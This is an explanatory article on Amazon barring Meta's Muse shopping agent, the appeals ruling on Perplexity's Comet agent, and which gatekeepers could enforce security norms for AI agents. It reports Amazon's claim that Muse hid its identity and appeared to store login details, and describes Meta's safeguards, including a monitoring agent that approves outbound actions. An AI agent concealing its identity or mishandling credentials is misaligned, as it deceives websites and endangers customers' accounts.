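Amazon gave security reasons for barring Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon objected to the agent because it hid its identity, appeared to store customers' login details and could open their order histories. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords. Meta also says that Muse runs in an isolated environment and asks for confirmation before sensitive actions. A monitoring agent has to approve anything Muse sends online. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* adds that Muse pays with a card number that works only once. Security experts recommend several of these protections.

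Amazon doesn't admit outside agents at all, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon sells through its own shopping agents and would rather keep customers on its own pages, so Meta could not have gained access for its agent, Muse, by passing a test. Proof has used the dispute to advertise x401, arguing that Muse lacked a way to prove its authority, but proving its authority would not have gained Muse access either.

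Amazon also supplies a vice-chair of FIDO's agent authentication group. It can help write a common credential for agents and still block every agent that carries one, because a shared format lets websites check an agent without requiring them to admit it.

A federal appeals court has made legal threats less useful to gatekeepers. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and won a preliminary order keeping the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser off its site. The appeals court set the order aside on 4 August 2026. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but the customer's own browser contacts Amazon. The judges therefore thought the customer was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers, and called the agent "a tool, not a person", as quoted in Mondaq's *Who’s Really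 At The Keyboard?* (2026). They also worried that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling is limited because it concerned a preliminary order and depended on how Comet works. An agent that contacts websites directly from its developer's servers might get less protection. Websites can still block agents by technical means and sue for breach of their terms of service. Amazon blocked Muse after the ruling.

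Other companies could refuse insecure agents with better effect:

- Card networks have the clearest means. Mastercard and Visa already handle some purchases by agents, and they could require FIDO's finished specifications through the same kind of contracts that enforce PCI DSS. Their reach ends at payments, so they could do nothing about an agent that only leaks email.
- Cloud providers could demand isolation and logs for every agent they host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for those customers, though, and also sell agents of their own.
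- Browser makers could restrict what an agent may do on a page. Several of them are agent developers too, and would be restricting their own products.
- Large buyers can write security terms into contracts, as they already do with general certificates. They will mainly protect themselves.
- Insurers could charge more, or refuse cover, when a company's agents lack basic controls. A liability insurer would take strangers' losses into account, but only if the law made the company pay for them.

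Apple could use Safari to shorten certificate lifetimes because it wanted websites to comply and stay reachable. Amazon doesn't similarly want Meta's agent to comply and gain access. Refusing access enforces a security norm only if agents that meet the norm are let in, and a gatekeeper will let them in only if it gains from their business. Card networks do gain, because they earn money on each purchase, but a shop with its own agent may prefer to exclude all outside agents.
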